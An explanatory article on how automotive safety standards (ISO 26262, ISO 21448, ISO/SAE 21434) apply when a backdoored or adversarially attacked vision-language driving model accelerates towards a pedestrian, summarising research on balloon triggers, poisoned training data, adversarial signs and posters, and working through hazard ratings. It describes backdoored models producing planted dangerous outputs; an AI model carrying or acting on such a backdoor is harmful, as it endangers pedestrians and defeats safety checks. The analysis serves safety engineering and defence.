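# Whether ISO 26262 and SOTIF treat a malicious physical trigger as a hazard in vision-language driving models

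## A vision-language model in a car and the standards it is judged by

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and outputs text. In a car, the images come from the cameras, and the output may describe the scene, choose a manoeuvre or explain one. Researchers have shown that someone who can alter such a model before delivery can plant a backdoor, or hidden behaviour, in it. The model works normally until an ordinary object, such as a red balloon, comes into view, and then it outputs an instruction to accelerate suddenly. Other attackers mislead an unaltered model by placing an adversarial object, which can be a pattern or a physical item, in front of it. In both attacks, the object in view is the trigger object.

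The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three standards that bear on the safety of such a car. ISO 26262 covers electronics and software that malfunction, ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as built, and ISO/SAE 21434, published jointly with the engineering society SAE International, covers attacks. An object that makes a driving model accelerate at a pedestrian shares features with all three kinds of problem. Whether an engineer who follows a given standard has to address it depends largely on how that standard defines a few ordinary words.

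### Where the model sits in a driving system

A conventional driving system works in stages. Perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A planner picks a manoeuvre and computes a trajectory, which is the path the car should follow and its speed at each point. Controllers then convert the trajectory into steering, braking and engine torque.

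A VLM can enter this chain at several points, and the choice determines which safeguards remain if its answer is wrong. With the least control, the model only supplies advice to a conventional planner. Its output might indicate that a police officer is directing traffic, which the planner combines with its own object list. If that output is wrong, the planner can still brake for a pedestrian detected by radar. A developer can also let the model select the manoeuvre ("slow down", "keep lane", "accelerate") and leave only the geometry to the planner. A wrong answer then reaches the planner as an instruction, and any protection for the pedestrian must come from a later check, such as automatic emergency braking. Or the model may output the trajectory itself, with no separate planner after it, in which case engineers call it a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

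NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 is a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters and published weights. It produces a 64-point trajectory and a short explanation, such as that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both NVIDIA employees, ran it on 1,996 recorded driving clips under eight kinds of image degradation (four strengths of noise, two of fog, a darkened picture and a brightened one). The explanation changed in about a third of the 15,968 runs, and in those runs the trajectory moved, on average, more than five times as far from its undisturbed course as in the others. But the amount of change in the wording had almost no relation to the size of the deviation, which was as large for a one-word substitution as for a complete rewrite. A driver or monitoring program that reads the explanations could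 therefore tell that the model had changed its decision, but not how dangerous the new decision was. The tests involved no attacker, so they don't show how the model would respond to a malicious trigger such as a balloon.

### A car, a pedestrian and a balloon

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h along a town street towards a pedestrian holding a red balloon. The model that controls the car's speed should command braking but commands acceleration instead. If the pedestrian is 20 metres away and the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, which is brisk but well within what ordinary cars can do, it reaches the pedestrian in about 1.8 seconds, travelling at nearly 50 km/h.

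In one version of the case, a driver supervises the system. This corresponds to Level 2 on the scale of driving automation that ISO (2022) adapted from SAE International for ISO 21448. The system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. Suppose the driver can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the brakes take effect one second after the acceleration begins, the car stops about two metres short of the pedestrian, but if they take a second and a half, it hits the pedestrian at roughly 36 km/h.

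In the other version, such as a Level 4 robotaxi, nobody supervises the system. It watches the road as well as driving, and it must handle its own failures within the conditions its maker specified (the operational design domain). If the vision-language model makes a dangerous mistake, only another part of the system can stop the car in time.

### What the three standards are for

ISO 26262 is the standard for functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers following it carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and give each dangerous event an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The level determines which of the standard's requirements apply. The current edition is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). ISO is preparing a successor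 and put the draft of its Part 8, on supporting processes, to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A camera may have no fault and still make a car dangerous because it cannot pick out a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. Engineers who follow the standard look for such limits and the conditions that expose them, then gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO has marked the current edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), for revision and had a working draft of the next edition in July 2026.

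The third standard, ISO/SAE International's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers the risk of attack on a vehicle's electronics, from first concept to decommissioning. Its main analytical procedure is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which engineers rate an attack by the damage it would do and how easily someone could carry it out. The standard defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions.

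A table at the front of ISO 21448 sorts the causes of dangerous events by the standard that covers them. Faults in the electronics go to ISO 26262. Functional insufficiencies go to ISO 21448, including those of AI-based algorithms, which have a separate row. Attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities go to ISO/SAE 21434. The balloon does not fit neatly into any one row, because a planted behaviour resembles a fault, an unaltered model's weakness to a printed pattern resembles an insufficiency, and anyone who exploits either is an attacker.

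The row on artificial intelligence also qualifies a remark by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who write that automotive safety standards do not yet cover VLA planners and who use ISO 21448 only as the closest available frame. The stated scope of ISO 21448 covers series-production systems at Levels 1 to 5 that rely on complex sensors and algorithms for situational awareness. A production car with a VLA planner seems to fall inside that scope, but its engineers lack guidance written for such a planner.

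### Hazards, malfunctions and insufficiencies

An ISO 26262 analysis starts from the item, the system or combination of systems that performs a vehicle-level function. ISO/SAE International adopted the term with small changes and gives braking as an example of such a function. On this reading, a VLM that passes an answer to a planner is a component, and the item is the automated driving function it belongs to. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, draw the boundary much wider, around the entire autonomous vehicle and the infrastructure that supports its operation, though they grant that the standard allows other readings. Under either reading, the word "accelerate" in the model's output is an event inside the item, while the car's sudden acceleration towards the pedestrian is the item's behaviour.

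ISO 26262, as Koopman and Widen report it, defines malfunctioning behaviour as a "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by such behaviour, and harm means physical injury to people. A hazardous event is a hazard combined with an operational situation. For example, unintended acceleration would be a hazard, and it would become a hazardous event if it happened at 30 km/h with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead.

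Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, point out that the approach implicitly assumes that a system is safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. One of their examples shows how this assumption can fail. A manufacturer programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h), against traffic law, which led to a recall for a safety defect. The cars had done what their designers intended, so they had not malfunctioned under the definition above.

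For ISO 21448, ISO changed a few words in the definition of hazard. "Malfunctioning" became "hazardous", and "of the item" became "at the vehicle level". Under this definition, a vehicle that behaves dangerously presents a hazard even if it is working as designed. Engineers then look for a functional insufficiency as the cause, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit in technical performance. For example, the specification may omit an unusual road sign, or a sensor may have a short range.

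An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. If the insufficiency lies in one element of the system, that element first produces a poor output, which may lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour either alone or together with other poor outputs. Harm follows only if someone can get hurt in the situation and the event is not brought under control. In the supervised car, the driver fails to control the event because they have fallen asleep. ISO classes this as indirect misuse, because the sleep makes the outcome worse without causing the car's behaviour.

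"Triggering condition" and "trigger object" sound alike and mean different things. ISO illustrates the triggering condition with an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The system's poor accuracy is the insufficiency, and the circumstance that leads to the mistake is the triggering condition. The example contains no trigger object, since nobody chose the sign in order to stop cars. The red balloon is a trigger object because an attacker did choose it. Whether its presence is a triggering condition as well depends on whether a functional insufficiency lies behind the acceleration, and the shared word does not settle that. (In ISO/SAE 21434 a "trigger" is something else again, a criterion for sorting incoming security information.)

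### What "certified" can mean

A supplier may advertise a driving computer as certified to ISO 26262. ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so the certificate comes from a private assessor, and its worth depends on what the assessor examined. ISO 26262 defines an audit as an examination of a process against its objectives, and an assessment as an examination of whether a characteristic of an item or element achieves the objectives of the standard. A company can therefore be certified for its software development process without any assessor having examined the model in a particular car.

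In the United States, manufacturers themselves declare that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which Koopman and Widen describe as specific tests of specific features, mostly of conventional vehicles. A car must pass these tests, but passing does not establish that it is safe. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can still investigate and require a recall when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

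Elsewhere, notably in the European Union, a public authority grants type approval, which is permission to sell a type of vehicle, and sets its own conditions, including some about attacks. A private certificate does not replace that approval. The standards are also not binding by themselves. Under the SAE International rules reprinted in ISO/SAE 21434, its use is "entirely voluntary", although a law or a purchasing contract can make it compulsory in practice.

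A component's certificate also depends on assumed requirements. The supplier of a VLM and its computer may sell the same unit to several carmakers and know little about their cars, so it has to assume what those cars will require. ISO includes this assumption in its definition of "ASIL capability", the capability of an item or element to meet assumed safety requirements at a given ASIL. ISO/SAE International use a parallel term, "out-of-context", for a component that its supplier develops without a specific item in mind, and give the example of a processing unit with assumed cybersecurity requirements.

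Suppose the supplier assumes that a separate function in the car will block acceleration whenever the radar detects an obstacle ahead. An assessor can confirm that the unit meets its requirements under that assumption. If a carmaker then installs the unit without the blocking function, the certificate is still accurate, but nothing in the car prevents it from accelerating towards the pedestrian.

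### The question

The balloon case therefore calls for more exact questions than whether the car is certified. Is the acceleration towards the pedestrian a hazard, as ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 defines the word? Must engineers consider the balloon as a cause when they analyse that hazard? Does it matter that someone intended the result?

These questions can have different answers. An engineer can list unintended acceleration as a hazard and require strict protection against it without considering that a balloon could cause it. Intent doesn't change the danger to a pedestrian, because the car accelerates just as fast when a balloon accidentally confuses an unmodified model as when an attacker hands out the balloon.

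## How an object in view can make a driving model accelerate

A backdoor and an adversarial object would look the same to a witness, since in both cases a car speeds up towards a pedestrian. But the attackers need different access and act at different times.

### What the attacker has to do

Planting a backdoor takes access to the model or its training data before the model goes into the car. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker is the model's supplier, who has full access to its architecture and parameters, can train it further, and passes the altered version to a company that builds driving systems. The attacker never has to touch the car. Anyone can later bring the trigger object into view, including people who know nothing about the attack. One of the paper's examples is a football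 in the street, which may well have children near it.

An attacker can also work through the training data alone. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes an attacker who slips a small share of altered video into the data that a developer uses for fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). The attacker controls no other part of the driving system, and the developer may be honest.

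An outsider has to find a weakness that the model already has. In *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has no contact with the vehicle and does not know the model's internal workings, but can test images on the same model beforehand and knows the instructions that the vehicle's software gives the model. The attacker then shows the camera a printed sign. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can also query the model, about 6,000 times for each design, but can place the result only where advertisements already hang. The attacker in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most restricted, because they cannot query the target model and have to develop the attack on other models, hoping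 that it carries over.

If the car travelling at 30 km/h has a backdoored model, the attacker may have finished work months earlier, and the pedestrian carrying the red balloon may know nothing about the attack. If the attack uses an adversarial object instead, someone has to prepare a particular design and put it in the right place in front of the camera. A plain red balloon would probably have no effect in that case. These differences affect the feasibility rating that a cybersecurity analysis has to give each attack.

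### The red balloon experiment

Ni and colleagues presented BadVLMDriver at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They describe it as the first backdoor attack on driving VLMs that works with physical objects. They altered two general-purpose models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and tested each with five trigger objects and two planted responses, sudden braking and sudden acceleration. They gave the models a road image and asked for the safe action for the car.

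The main test used 1,000 images that the researchers had kept out of training, taken from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The attack success rate is how often the model gave the planted response when the researchers had added the trigger object to the images with editing software. The false attack rate is how often it gave that response to the same images without the object. The table gives the results for sudden acceleration.

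| Trigger object | LLaVA-1.5: attack success | LLaVA-1.5: false attacks | MiniGPT-4: attack success | MiniGPT-4: false attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 87.6% | 1.6% | 66.8% | 0.0% |
| Balloon | 89.5% | 1.1% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Football | 65.2% | 0.5% | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| Rose | 70.1% | 1.8% | 60.7% | 0.3% |
| Fire hydrant | 57.8% | 2.1% | 64.7% | 0.0% |

When the planted response was sudden braking, the attack success rate ranged from 57.1% to 89.3% and the false attack rate from 0.3% to 3.7%. These figures are probably less exact than they look, because the paper elsewhere gives different results (83.3% success and 0.3% false attacks) for what appears to be the same set-up with the balloon and LLaVA-1.5.

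The false attack rate, which is the share of images without the object that still produce the planted response, matters as much as the success rate, because a model that accelerated at random would fail any routine check. Ni and colleagues built some cruder versions for comparison, which had false attack rates between 35% and 100%. The finished version with the balloon had a rate of 1.1%, which has consequences for validation testing.

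The same kind of editing software produced both the training images and the test images, so the model might have learned to react to traces of the editing instead of the balloon. A second test on real photographs largely addresses this concern. The researchers took or collected 100 photographs of people holding balloons, along with 25 each of traffic cones and footballs. LLaVA-1.5 called for sudden acceleration on 92% of the balloon photographs. With only 100 photographs, chance could move that figure by about five points either way, but it could not explain the result. The trigger tended to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one with many parked bicycles.

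A buyer who compared the altered models with the original on standard tests of answering questions about images, which don't concern driving, would have noticed almost no difference. On VQAv2, the clean LLaVA-1.5 scored 79.83 and the ten altered versions scored between 79.55 and 79.68. On GQA, the clean model scored 63.28 and the altered versions scored between 62.87 and 63.09.

Ni and colleagues also tried to remove the football backdoor from LLaVA-1.5 by training the model further on clean images from nuScenes' rear cameras. The attack's success rate generally fell as they added images, and 3,000 samples largely removed the backdoor. They still consider this defence impractical because it takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a clean model, which companies that rely on outside suppliers want to avoid.

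This seems too pessimistic for a large carmaker, which could easily gather 3,000 images and would not need to know the trigger to train on them. Checking that the training had worked would be harder. The researchers could measure the drop because they knew to show the model footballs, but a carmaker that had never heard of the trigger would not know to run that test. The researchers also did not repeat the experiment with the balloon, which had been the more effective trigger.

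### Later backdoors

A planted response can also be dangerous because it is slow. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack triggered by a faint reflection in the image, such as that of a bicycle or a car. When the altered model detected the reflection, it gave a long irrelevant passage, either a funny story or a software update notice, before its answer. With a tenth of the training images altered, this happened on 0% to 46% of the images with a reflection, depending on the model, the reflected object and the passage. With a fifth altered, the rate reached 71%. In one comparison, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229.

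The answer that followed the passage was usually still correct, so the danger is the delay. At 30 km/h a car covers 8.3 metres every second, which is over 40% of the distance to a pedestrian 20 metres away. But Liu and colleagues counted words and did not time a vehicle's response. They also overlaid the reflections digitally, so it is uncertain whether a real reflection in a windscreen or shop window would have the same effect.

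In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Wang, Liang and colleagues combined graffiti on a wall with a change in the language of the model's question, for example from English to Chinese. Averaged over three levels of tampering with the training data, the combination produced the planted output in 86.67% of cases on a model with 235 million parameters and in 90% on one with 769 million. The false attack rate averaged 0.19% and 0%, respectively. On normal questions, the altered models scored slightly better than the clean ones on most measures of text quality.

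These numbers are weak evidence about graffiti, though. Graffiti alone worked in only 30% of cases on the smaller model and 11.67% on the larger, while changing the language alone worked in 85% and 95%. Someone painting graffiti cannot change the language of the prompts that a car's software sends to its model. The test was also small. Each success rate for a single level of tampering is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that it was measured on about twenty examples.

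The attack by Shuai and colleagues affects the car's planned motion more directly. It targets a video world model, which predicts the next few frames of the camera's view, rather than a VLM. A separate action module uses the prediction to compute waypoints, the positions through which the car should pass. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. The attackers altered 5% of the world model's training sequences and left the action module's training data unchanged. In 86.2% of the test sequences, the altered world model predicted a road without the rider, and the action module planned to keep going or accelerate when it should have planned to slow down, yield or stop.

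In this design, the rider in danger is also the trigger, so nobody has to place anything on the road. The design also shows that a clean planning component gives little protection if it relies entirely on a corrupted description of the scene. The researchers tested this only on recorded drives into which they had edited the rider, so no vehicle moved in response.

Outside driving, researchers have tried physical triggers on real robots. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor in models that control object-handling robots, and the trigger on the real robot was a blue cube. Like the graffiti attack, this backdoor also needs a change to the text, in this case a set phrase in the robot's instruction.

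### Signs and posters that mislead an unaltered model

Burbano and colleagues tested signs with readable words on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, neither of which had been tampered with or specially trained for driving. In one scene, a car stands at a crossing while pedestrians walk in front of it. A sign reading "Proceed" did not change the model's decision to stop, but the same word in different colours made it decide to go.

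On street images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 82% of the time, compared with 2% without a sign. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 33% to 51%, so much of the apparent success against that model came from mistakes it would have made anyway.

The researchers then tested printed signs using a small robotic vehicle with a second one blocking its path. GPT-4o instructed the vehicle to move forward in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the blocking vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside it. In one answer, the model correctly recognised the obstacle and warned of a possible collision if the vehicle moved forward, but still instructed it to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

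Training a model to ignore all written text would be unsafe because some signs carry warnings that a car must obey. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a misleading roadside advertisement led an unprotected model to order a right turn. An unprotected model told to drive forward drove on past a "Road Closed" sign.

Fernandez and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the case of the car and the pedestrian. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walks across. A poster on a bus shelter carries a pattern that the researchers designed to make the model output that the road is clear and the driver should accelerate. Of the three driving models they tested, Dolphins gave the dangerous recommendation in 73.1% of frames, OmniDrive in 71.8% and LeapVAD in 68.4%. Without the pattern, the models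 made inappropriate recommendations in about 4% to 6% of frames across this scene and a second one on a highway.

The poster worked best at 10 to 25 metres, the range in which the car has to commit to braking. Over the two scenes, the wrong answers persisted on average for six to eight consecutive frames, or three to four seconds at half a second per frame. That is longer than the accelerating car in the running example takes to reach the pedestrian. The pattern also affected what the models reported seeing. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the pattern and in 21% with it. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames with the pattern, but often without making a safe recommendation.

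Fernandez and colleagues call their experiments closed-loop, meaning that the model's output moves the vehicle and so changes what the camera records next. However, their results measure how often the model gave a wrong text answer, as a share of frames. They report no collisions, so the experiment does not establish that the simulated car would have hit anyone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues let Dolphins choose the manoeuvres of two small robotic vehicles on an indoor track, and stuck printed patterns on a stop sign and on another vehicle that served as an obstacle. The vehicles completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patterns, but only 2 of 18 with the patterns in place. In one run a vehicle drove straight into the obstacle. The number of runs is small and the vehicles had trouble even without an attack, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The attack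 was designed to cause any serious mistake, so the results do not show that an attacker could reliably make a vehicle accelerate.

The same researchers also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA with LMDrive, a model that controls the car directly. The average driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, fell from 49.3 to 40.0. The effect was much weaker than on the track. The attack also required more access, because the researchers altered the camera images digitally at intervals instead of placing an object in the scene.

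### From a wrong answer to a moving car

Most of this evidence consists of text answers to still images. *PhysPatch* (2025), another study of printed patterns, used the first frame of each of 1,000 driving scenes and included commercial models but no models built for driving. Success rates in such tests are per image, not per encounter with a pedestrian. A car runs its model repeatedly as it approaches. A planner that waits for several matching answers could discard an isolated mistake, but one that acts immediately might accelerate after a single wrong answer. If errors last as long as Fernandez and colleagues found, waiting for three to five matching frames would not help.

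The models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, are also old for this field. Both date from 2023, and some newer driving models work quite differently. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving from camera images, the car's recent path and a fixed English prompt. Since no one asks the model what the safe action would be, an attack that depends on changing the language of the question would have no obvious way to work. An attack that changes the model's words would still have to change its trajectory.

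In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in closed-loop simulation. They corrupted the text input with scrambled words, stray characters and odd capitals, and left the camera images alone. By their measure, the attack pushed the car off course in up to 72% of cases, and collisions increased. But changes in the stated reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the trajectory, much as Priyadershi and Frtunikj found when they degraded the images. The reasoning sometimes changed without affecting how the car drove, and in other cases the path shifted a long way with hardly any change in the reasoning. A test that scores only the text could therefore overstate the danger of an attack or miss it.

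*VLADriveBench* (2026) inserted reasoning into Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. Reasoning that called for acceleration lengthened the planned trajectory, and reasoning that called for braking shortened it. The inserted text could cause crashes when the obstacle did not stand out clearly in the image, but when it did, the models tended to follow the visual input instead. The paper treats the size of these effects as an upper limit because the models had trained on real footage and the simulator's images were unfamiliar to them. These results suggest that a pedestrian in plain view at 20 metres might keep such a model from accelerating even if its reasoning were wrong. This might not hold for a backdoor, which could change how the model responds to the image itself.

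The tests by Ni and colleagues and by Fernandez and colleagues also had no driver, and no planner or emergency brake acting on the model's answers. They therefore don't show whether a driver supervising a car that had behaved well until then would react in time, or whether a radar-based emergency brake would detect the pedestrian and override the model.

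## What the ISO 26262 hazard analysis asks about sudden acceleration

Engineers can carry out the ISO 26262 hazard analysis without knowing about backdoors. They start from what the car is supposed to do, list the ways it could do something else, and rate how dangerous each would be on the road. They look for causes later. However, an engineer who does know about backdoors can easily rate the danger too low.

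Carmakers rarely publish these analyses. One published example is *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017), which covers a driverless vehicle that shields roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h. The team extracted the vehicle's functions from a system description, derived the malfunctioning behaviour and then the hazards, combined the hazards with road situations, and assigned integrity levels and safety goals. Although the vehicle is slow and has few functions, they needed several rounds to reach a result that all the experts accepted.

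### From the item to the hazard

The analysis begins by defining the item. The 2011 edition of the standard, since replaced, required this definition to cover the item's purpose and operating modes, its operating conditions, the relevant laws, the behaviour expected of it and the consequences if it does not behave that way. Lindland (2025), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, works through the corresponding clauses of the 2018 edition for an emergency brake.

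In the running example, the item could be an automated driving function that controls the car's speed on town streets. It contains the cameras, the radar, the VLM and the planner, and it sends requests to the engine and the brakes. In the supervised version, the driver must also be able to override it by pressing a pedal.

ISO's 2011 list also includes known failure modes and hazards. An engineer who had read Ni and colleagues might list a balloon here as a possible trigger for a backdoor in a supplied model. But the next steps work equally well without that entry.

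Engineers then apply guide words, such as "no", "too much" or "too late", to each function. The technique, called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry, where a team might ask what happens if a valve lets too much fluid through. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues found no guide words in the HAZOP standard for the tasks of an automated vehicle, so they wrote their own. Lindland uses seven failure modes, including omission, excess, erratic behaviour and acting too soon or too late.

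The table applies some common guide words to speed control. Where it gives numbers, the car is travelling at 30 km/h and the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead.

| Guide word | What the car does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Does not brake | Hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h after 2.4 seconds |
| Too little | Brakes at only 1 metre per second squared | Hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h |
| Too late | Brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but only after 2 seconds | Hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h |
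| Unintended | Accelerates at 3 metres per second squared | Hits the pedestrian at nearly 50 km/h after 1.8 seconds |
| Too much | Pulls away harder than planned | Approaches people further along the street too fast |
| Too early | Speeds up before the crossing is clear | Accelerates towards someone still in the road |

"Unintended", "too much" and "too early" all describe acceleration that the situation does not call for, so engineers would probably group them as one hazard, unintended acceleration. The name describes the car's motion and not its cause, which could be a broken sensor, a programming error or a physical trigger such as a balloon.

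That omission is deliberate. According to ISO's 2011 edition, the integrity level rests on the item's functional behaviour, so engineers do not necessarily need to know its detailed design. Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020) took the same approach in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, a study of errant accelerator signals in electric cars for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They identified hazards such as uncontrolled vehicle propulsion, rated them and set seven safety goals before they searched for causes. The study produced 202 system safety requirements.

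Engineers then combine the hazard with operational situations to obtain the hazardous events. Unintended acceleration may hurt nobody on an empty test track, but it can kill on a town street. (The analysis also presupposes that the acceleration is malfunctioning behaviour, which someone could dispute if a supplier planted it on purpose.)

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity (S) is the extent of the injuries. Exposure (E) is how likely the car is to be in the situation. Controllability (C) is how well the people involved could avoid the harm.

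| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple: at least 99% of people would avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1% of operating time | Normal: at least 90% would avoid it |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death | Medium: 1% to 10% of operating time | Difficult or impossible: fewer than 90% would avoid it |
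| 4 | (no such class) | High: over 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

A second table converts the three ratings into an ASIL or QM. QM, short for quality management, means the carmaker's ordinary quality process is enough. ISO notes in the 2018 vocabulary that QM is not an ASIL.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
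| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The ASIL in the table depends on the sum of the three class numbers, and a total of 10 gives ASIL D, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. An event with a zero in any column needs no ASIL.

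Lindland assigns an event to severity class S3 if the people hit have at least a 10% chance of a critical or fatal injury. A car that hits a pedestrian at nearly 50 km/h can plausibly reach that threshold, so S3 is the cautious choice. In the supervised version, a driver who brakes late would hit the pedestrian at only 36 km/h, but lowering the rating to S2 for that reason would count the driver's braking twice, once under severity and again under controllability.

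*A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) calls exposure one of the more difficult parts of the rating. According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, engineers can estimate it from the share of operating time a car spends in a situation or from how often the situation arises. Frequency suits errors that stay hidden until a particular situation occurs, such as an airbag fault that shows up only in a collision, and a backdoor is hidden in much the same way.

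Rated by frequency, the exposure is E4, because a car used in town has a pedestrian ahead of it on almost every trip. Rated by duration, the exposure depends on how narrowly the engineer describes the situation. Most town cars easily spend more than 10% of their operating time driving in town, but they may not spend that much with somebody in their path within 20 metres, and the rating could then fall to E3. E4 seems right by either method for a robotaxi that spends all day in a city centre. Lindland advises that, in such borderline cases, a company will fare better in court with an honest ASIL D than with an ASIL C it had to argue for.

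The driverless car gets C3 because no driver is there to intervene. Its total is 10 (S3, E4, C3), which gives ASIL D. If a supervising driver can usually stop the other car, that car gets C2 and a total of 9, which gives ASIL C. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that C3 will be the general rating from Level 3 upwards.

### Whether anyone could stop the car in time

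The C2 rating for the supervised car is open to challenge because the driver may not brake in time. The brakes themselves are strong enough. According to Edmunds' *NASA Says Vehicle Electronic Throttles Safe*, NASA's researchers found that brakes have much more power than an engine at full throttle.

If the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared and can brake at 8, the brakes must take effect within about 1.1 seconds of the acceleration starting to stop the car short of a pedestrian 20 metres away. In that time, the driver has to notice the acceleration, recognise that it is wrong, move a foot to the brake pedal and press hard. C2 applies only if at least nine in ten drivers can do this. If the pedestrian were 40 metres away, drivers would have about 2.2 seconds, and C2 would be much easier to justify. But the poster that Fernandez and colleagues tested worked best at 10 to 25 metres,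 so an engineer should not assume the longer distance.

This rating assumes an average driver in suitable condition, with standard training. That excludes a driver who has fallen asleep, but an awake driver may also react slowly, particularly after months in which the car has always braked for pedestrians. Lindland usually rates Level 1 and Level 2 systems C1, because the driver has to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel. But he also writes that drivers of the more capable "L2+" systems would have no chance of reacting to a sudden catastrophic failure. With S3 and E4, C1 gives ASIL B and C3 gives ASIL D, so the judgement about the driver can change the result by two levels.

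*Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) assigned ASIL C to unintended acceleration in a car with ordinary cruise control. A carmaker could cite that as a precedent for giving the supervised VLM car the same level. But at a distance of 20 metres, C3 seems better supported, which would put both versions of the car at ASIL D.

The pedestrian might also get out of the way, but sources differ on whether controllability covers reactions by anyone other than the driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2018 edition defines controllability as avoiding harm through the driver's timely reactions. Lindland's account of the 2018 requirements includes other people involved in the situation, and *ISO 26262 Definitions*, published by the safety-analysis software maker Ansys, refers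 to "the persons involved". Stolte and colleagues took the broader view because their vehicle carries nobody, and rated how well the surrounding traffic could respond.

This made a large difference to their results. They rated failures to detect and react to obstacles only QM, because people could generally avoid a vehicle moving so slowly. The pedestrian with the balloon has 1.8 seconds. If it takes one second to realise that the car won't stop, 0.8 seconds remain to step clear. Some people would manage that, but probably fewer than nine in ten, so the driverless car stays at C3.

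### Rating the balloon instead of the road

Suppose an engineer who has read about the red balloon adds the row "The car accelerates towards a pedestrian holding a red balloon" to the analysis. Most drivers meet such a pedestrian less than once a year, so exposure is E1 on the frequency scale. With S3 and C3, the total is 7, and the driverless car drops from ASIL D to ASIL A. The supervised car, with C2, drops to QM and needs no safety goal.

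According to Lindland, QM can apply under the 2018 edition when several unlikely circumstances have to coincide to create the dangerous situation. An engineer who counted the altered model, the balloon and the pedestrian as three such circumstances could argue that QM applies even to the driverless car.

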